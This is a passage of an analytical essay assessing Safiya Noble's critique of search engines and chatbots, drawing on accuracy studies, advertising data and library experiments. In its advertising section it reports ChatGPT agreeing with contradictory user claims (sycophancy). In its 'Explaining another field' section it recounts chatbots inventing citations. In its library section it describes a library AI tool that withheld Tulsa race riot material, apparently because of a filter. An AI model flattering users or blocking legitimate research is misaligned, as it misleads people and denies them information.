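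A nonprofit attempt went wrong for a different reason. In 2015 the Knight Foundation gave the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, $250,000 for early work on a "Knowledge Engine" that would help people find trustworthy public information. Wikipedia's volunteers were angry that they had heard so little about it. Wikimedia's director resigned in February 2016 after a wider revolt by staff and volunteers, and Wikimedia denied that it had ever meant to compete with Google. Noble's engines would depend on librarians much as Wikipedia depends on its volunteers, so it would be wise to consult librarians first.

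### Could a public engine use Google's data?

In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. His remedies decision of September 2025 let Google keep its Chrome browser but ordered it to share some data with "qualified competitors". They would get a one-time copy of part of Google's index data, including web addresses, the dates when Google first saw and last crawled each page, and spam scores. They would also get some data on what users search for and click. Google doesn't have to share its other measures of page quality or the pages themselves.

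Nothing in this excludes nonprofits. But a qualified competitor has to pass security and privacy checks and show that it plans to invest and compete in the search market, which doesn't suit a consortium of libraries well. An open index also presumably couldn't publish data it received on those terms. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to delay the data sharing during the appeal, so the data would be an unreliable basis for a public engine.

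The address list and spam scores would save a public crawler a lot of wasted effort. The click data is less useful for Noble's purposes because it records what most people chose, and she complains that Google builds for the majority. An engine that learned its ranking from those clicks would favor the majority too.

### Would anyone use it?

The obvious objection is that hardly anyone would use a public-interest search engine. Google handled nearly 90% of general search queries in the United States in 2020. In 2021 it paid $26.3 billion to Apple and other companies, mostly to be the default search engine on their devices and browsers. Every three hours, that came to about as much as the Open Web Index's entire EU grant. Companies with more money than a library have started search engines that failed. IAC, which owned Ask.com, launched RushmoreDrive, a search engine for Black Americans, in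 2008 and closed it the next year.

In the interview with Dawson and McLeod, Noble replies that public alternatives can be "part of the broader information landscape". She says they don't have to replace Google, and that their existence would help people see Google as an advertising platform. This is reasonable in some cases. A specialist engine for disability, for example, could be well worth its cost with a few thousand regular users. But her argument doesn't address someone like Roof, who would have had to choose the public engine over Google before he knew there was anything wrong with his question.

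An experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) suggests a way to reach more people. When they made Google users choose between search engines, Bing's share rose by only about one percentage point. When they paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, a third of those who accepted wanted to keep it. Many people whose default the researchers changed to Bing also never changed it back. So a public engine is unlikely to win users just by being available, but it might keep many of those who start using it.

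Schools and libraries choose the default search engine on their own computers, so a public engine could start there, where a librarian or teacher is also nearby to help. Kagi, a commercial search engine, has been trying this with a pilot that gives selected libraries 12 months of free access on their public workstations. It plans to offer a paid license afterwards.

Curation can also reach people who never leave Google. In 2021 Google began adding a menu beside its results that often shows Wikipedia's description of the site. Someone who finds a group like the Council of Conservative Citizens in the results can learn from the menu, before clicking through to the site, that the group is white supremacist. Unpaid editors wrote that description and Google shows it for free, but only to people who open the menu.

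## What is lost when chatbots replace curated knowledge

A public-interest search engine would now have to compete with chatbots as well as Google, and Noble thinks chatbots are worse. In January 2024 she told Social Science Space that ChatGPT takes search "in the wrong direction", because it makes trustworthy information even harder to tell from advertising. She gave fuller reasons in late 2025 to My Robot Teacher and in *The Questions For AI*, an interview with Wakelee-Lynch for Loyola Marymount University's magazine.

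Noble says that a search engine returns a ranked list, while a chatbot returns one answer, and its human-like manner makes that answer seem like the best of everything humanity has produced. The model learned from both peer-reviewed research and "all the subreddits" (Reddit's discussion forums), and readers can't see which of this material reviewers, publishers or librarians had checked. Because chatbots do well on banal questions, people come to trust them on consequential ones.

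### One answer or a list?

When ChatGPT came out in 2022, it wrote its answers from patterns learned in training and couldn't look anything up. Noble almost immediately tested it on subjects she knew well, and it invented citations, including some that credited joint papers to real scholars who "don't actually like each other".

Most chatbots now search the web when a question seems to need it. The software turns the question into search queries, fetches some pages and gives their text to the model along with the question. The model then writes an answer with links. Readers again get a list of sources, but they see the answer first.

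Many people don't open it. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*. In the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026, a survey of almost 100,000 people, 42% of those who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through, as Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reports. (Some coverage gives 4%. That is probably the same finding with everyone surveyed as the base, since about 10% use chatbots for news.)

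Google puts AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above its ordinary results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a randomized field experiment in which the summaries cut clicks on organic results by 38% and did not make users more satisfied.

Noble is therefore right that people look at fewer sources, but the old list of results was less of a safeguard than she implies, because so many searchers clicked the first result. Search engines also still return plain lists much of the time. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and got an AI Overview for 64.7% of those phrased as questions, but for only 9.5% of the rest.

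### Forum posts and peer review

The training data is as mixed as Noble says. In 2020, OpenAI published the mix of training data for GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. About 22% of the text sampled in training came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and about 3% came from Wikipedia. Google and OpenAI have since paid to license Reddit posts as well.

Libraries also hold unreliable works, but they label them in the catalog, so mixing alone isn't the problem. Developers filter their training text and then train the model further to prefer some answers over others, so the model may well have learned to give more weight to a journal article than to a forum post. But nobody can look up how the model classed a particular work, the way they can in a library catalog. Companies could be more open about how they train their models. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and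 the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a publicly funded language model whose training data anyone can inspect.

Web search adds a second mix of sources. In 2026 Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, collected 12,542 answers about news and current affairs from four chatbots. More than 45% cited at least one commercial source, such as a retailer or an investment bank, and about 15% cited a foreign state-controlled outlet, according to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*. Claude cited the Chinese state tabloid Global Times on the United States' form of government. Noble is worried about readers who don't know the paper well enough to discount it.

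### Can readers see who checked?

A link restores some of what Noble says is missing, because it names the journal or newspaper that did the checking, but it only helps if the source supports the sentence. Xu and colleagues broke AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. The cited pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims. Another 7.0% didn't appear in the text the researchers' software could retrieve, though some of those may have been in parts it missed.

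The cited sites were on average more credible than the first page of ordinary search results, but the quality of the sources had little effect on whether the claims matched them. This matters for Noble's proposal because even when a librarian chooses excellent sources, the model's answers can still misrepresent them.

Earlier tools did far worse. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools with 1,600 queries. Each query included an excerpt from a news article and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and URL. The center chose excerpts that an ordinary Google search traced to the original article within the first three results. The AI tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News*.

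Chatbot errors are most damaging when they are attributed to a reputable source. In 2026 Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The story came from a video impersonating the magazine. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that an official of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, complained that AI companies make bylines and editorial principles "invisible to audiences". The linguist Emily Bender makes a similar objection, drawing on library science, in *Information Access as a Public Good* (2024). She argues that chatbots damage the relationship between people and the sources of what they read.

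### Do people trust chatbots too much?

Surveys differ on how much people trust AI for information. Just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, told the BBC they completely trust AI to summarize information accurately. But in the Digital News Report, only 20% of people worldwide and 6% in Britain trusted chatbots' answers about news, while 37% worldwide trusted the news in general. Among people who use chatbots for news, 44% trusted the answers, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

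None of this shows that a human-like manner causes the trust, because people who already trust chatbots are more likely to use them. Fluent prose alone may be enough to earn trust. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of AI Overviews on medical questions, cites a review suggesting that people find health misinformation more credible when AI writes it than when humans do. AI Overviews aren't conversational, and many readers may not realize that a machine wrote them.

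Good evidence supports half of Noble's point about easy questions. In a 2025 study by the EBU and the BBC, journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?"

The other half of Noble's claim, that good answers to easy questions make people careless about hard ones, is unproven. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), many respondents said they verify AI answers, especially on health and politics. This is the opposite of what Noble predicts, though people may overstate how often they check. A direct test would first give one group good answers to a run of easy questions, then give everyone a wrong answer to a hard one and compare how many people in each group check it.

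### "A little bit more than 50 percent reliable"

Noble told Wakelee-Lynch that the latest research puts large language models at "a little bit more than 50 percent reliable", but she didn't name the research. She may have meant the EBU and BBC study published that October, in which 45% of answers had at least one significant issue and 55% had none, though this is a guess based only on the numbers. A September report from NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sites, fits less well. It found that chatbots spread false claims 35% of the time on controversial news topics.

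The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a test of the free versions of four assistants by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 core questions to the assistants, working in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing and context, and checked whether the answers separated fact from opinion or wrongly attributed opinions to the broadcaster.

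| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raises the average considerably, since the other three assistants together come to about 34%. Sourcing was the most common fault, affecting 31% of all answers, while 20% had significant accuracy problems. So if Noble's figure comes from this study, "50 percent reliable" overstates how often the assistants got their facts wrong.

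Each question also asked the assistant, unusually, to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which gave it more chances to misquote that broadcaster. The judges worked for organizations that compete with chatbots for an audience. Nobody ran the same test on a page of search results.

The assistants were already improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in its first study to 37%. The EBU said in *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it was looking for ways to repeat the work on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still quoting the 2025 figures.

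Newer tests vary too much to support a single error rate. Forum AI found at least one factual error in about 30% of answers, ranging from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok. AI judges marked the answers and agreed with the human experts' consensus 86% of the time, so small differences between chatbots mean little. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many of the answers were accurate and that none repeated the central falsehood on the charity's more sensitive civic questions. The usual faults were outdated facts and rules from one part of the United Kingdom presented as if they applied throughout it.

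### Chatbots and search engines on propaganda

Noble's main conclusion is that chatbots make it harder than search engines do to separate evidence from propaganda. An experiment from the summer of 2026 tested almost exactly that. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines.

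The chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge it at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%), according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages (15%), even though a page passed if just one relevant link didn't repeat the falsehood uncritically. One of the four engines was the Russian engine Yandex, so Google alone may have done better than that average.

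This is fairly strong evidence against Noble, at least for known falsehoods in English. The leading questions resemble Dylann Roof's search because the person asking has already accepted a false premise. A chatbot can point out that the premise is false, which a list of links can't do. However, AI summaries on search pages did worse than the ordinary links. Google's summaries mostly got the stories right, but Bing's mostly didn't.

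The chatbots also depend on the people Noble wants to fund, because they can't report a correction that nobody has written. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76% of those that none had. Some of that gap may come from wider coverage, since fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories.

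### Advertising

ChatGPT had no ads when Noble first accused it of blurring advertising and information. OpenAI began testing them in the United States in February 2026, on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. The company said it would label the ads, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT writes. It also promised to keep them away from health and politics, where answers influenced by advertisers would do the most harm.

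Subscriptions still mattered more to OpenAI. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that about 70% of its roughly $13 billion in annual recurring revenue came from people paying for ChatGPT, who were only about 5% of users. Google's search ads brought in $198 billion in 2024. Google also shows ads on pages with AI Overviews, sometimes above the summary. Xu and colleagues found that at least half of the pages cited in those summaries carry display ads, so their publishers lose money when readers don't click.

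The advertising argument therefore applies to Google's summaries but only partly to chatbots. Removing ads also doesn't make answers accurate. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads, yet in Forum AI's test 41% of Claude's answers contained an error, compared with 9% of ChatGPT's.

Businesses can influence answers without buying ads. When asked what liberals think about gun regulation, Claude and Grok both cited Ammo.com, an ammunition retailer with a blog. This resembles the search optimization Noble studied. A company that depends on subscriptions also has a reason to please its users, and Noble calls chatbots "sycophantic". When Forum AI's testers told ChatGPT that voter ID laws protect democracy, and then that these laws threaten it, ChatGPT agreed both times.

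### What happens to the sources

Chatbots and AI summaries rely on public sources and send them fewer visitors. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that AI Overviews cut traffic to affected English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen about 8% in a year, and attributed the drop partly to AI answers and partly to social video. Wikipedia finds its donors and new editors among its visitors, so when it loses visitors it also loses potential donors and editors.

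News sites lose advertising as well. A trade group of premium publishers found that visits from Google Search fell by a median of 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier. The travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell 90%. But publishers in trouble are the ones who get noticed, so the randomized experiment is the better guide to the effect of the summaries themselves.

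AI companies' crawlers also raise costs for the sites they visit. Wikimedia can serve popular pages cheaply from copies kept close to readers, but crawlers also fetch obscure pages, which have to come from its main data centers at greater cost. In April 2025 it reported that bots made up 35% of page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. The GLAM-E Lab, a research group that works with cultural institutions, surveyed 43 libraries, archives, museums and similar bodies that year. Recent traffic had risen at 39 of them, and 27 of those blamed bots collecting AI training data. Some of their sites had gone down under the load.

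Noble's complaint that technology companies weaken public institutions is much stronger here than in her argument about taxes. The companies use the institutions' work, while the institutions pay for extra servers and get fewer readers. Some companies do pay for such work. In January 2026, Wikimedia named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and others as customers of its paid data service, but a town archive doesn't have Wikipedia's bargaining power.

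### Explaining another field

Noble's hosts on My Robot Teacher, Sarah Senk and Taiyo Inoue, told her why they like chatbots. Senk teaches literature and Inoue teaches mathematics at California State University. Senk admitted that she might roll her eyes if a mathematician asked her to explain critical theory, but said she could ask ChatGPT to explain a concept in terms he would understand. Inoue said he had learned a lot that way.

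Noble answered with the example of her invented citations and asked how anyone without a doctorate in the field would have spotted them. In this case Senk could read the explanation and correct it, but a student working alone has nobody to do that. Such students often had nobody to ask before chatbots either, and a mostly right explanation may be better than none. Chatbots can also find what a searcher would miss. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that one had found him the only existing debunking of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish.

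### Chatbots in libraries

Libraries could buy AI subscriptions and offer them free, as they do with databases. People who can't pay would then get the better, ad-free versions, but AI companies would still control the answers. California State has done something similar by giving its students and staff ChatGPT. Senk said most of the faculty opposed the deal, and Noble sees it as a transfer of taxpayers' money to Silicon Valley.

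A library can also run its own chatbot. Information Matters' *Speaking the Language of AI* (2026) recommends this as a way to keep AI's convenience without what makes it unreliable. Its example is the library at San José State University, where Noble took a master's degree in sociology. Other librarians want less AI, and in The Nation's *Librarians Are Helping the Public Ditch AI* (2026), Hannah Cyrus and Alison Macrina discuss how library workers help people avoid it.

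A chatbot that answers only from a library's collection, with a link to each source, would meet most of Noble's standard. Librarians would choose the sources, readers could trace them, and no advertiser would fund the chatbot. The University of Iceland's service on Europe already works this way in its curated mode.

It would still have two weaknesses. The model could misreport a good source, so somebody would have to check a sample of its answers. And most libraries would rent the model from a company whose rules they didn't write. In 2025 librarians found that a research assistant Clarivate sells to libraries returned nothing when asked about the Tulsa race riot of 1921, in which a white mob destroyed a Black neighborhood, apparently because of a content filter in the Microsoft service it ran on. The library still had its books on the subject, but the tool didn't search for them. A library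 that ran an open model on its own computers could change such a filter, if it could afford the staff.

### Noble's remedies

Noble told Wakelee-Lynch that chatbots are among the most dangerous products on the market and need "an incredible amount of regulation". Her concerns go beyond wrong answers to include chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves. She expects lawsuits to put pressure on investors, and she thinks workers and consumers will demand divestment from surveillance and anti-democratic technologies, including by their pension funds.

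Noble wants her students to ask "Is it worth it for me to use it?" and whether they could work out an answer without AI, but she doesn't call for a ban. In September 2026, she discussed AI with Harriot (2026) in the video *Is A.I. Going to Murder Us?* Its description includes the question of whether AI is a bigger threat than capitalism, white supremacy or authoritarianism, and the suggestion that "we might not have to choose".

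The advice to ask whether AI is worth using makes sense for ChatGPT, which people have to open. It doesn't help much with AI Overviews, which reach far more people and, NPR reports, can't be turned off by Google's users. A regulator could require an off switch, which would be a much smaller step than building a public search engine.
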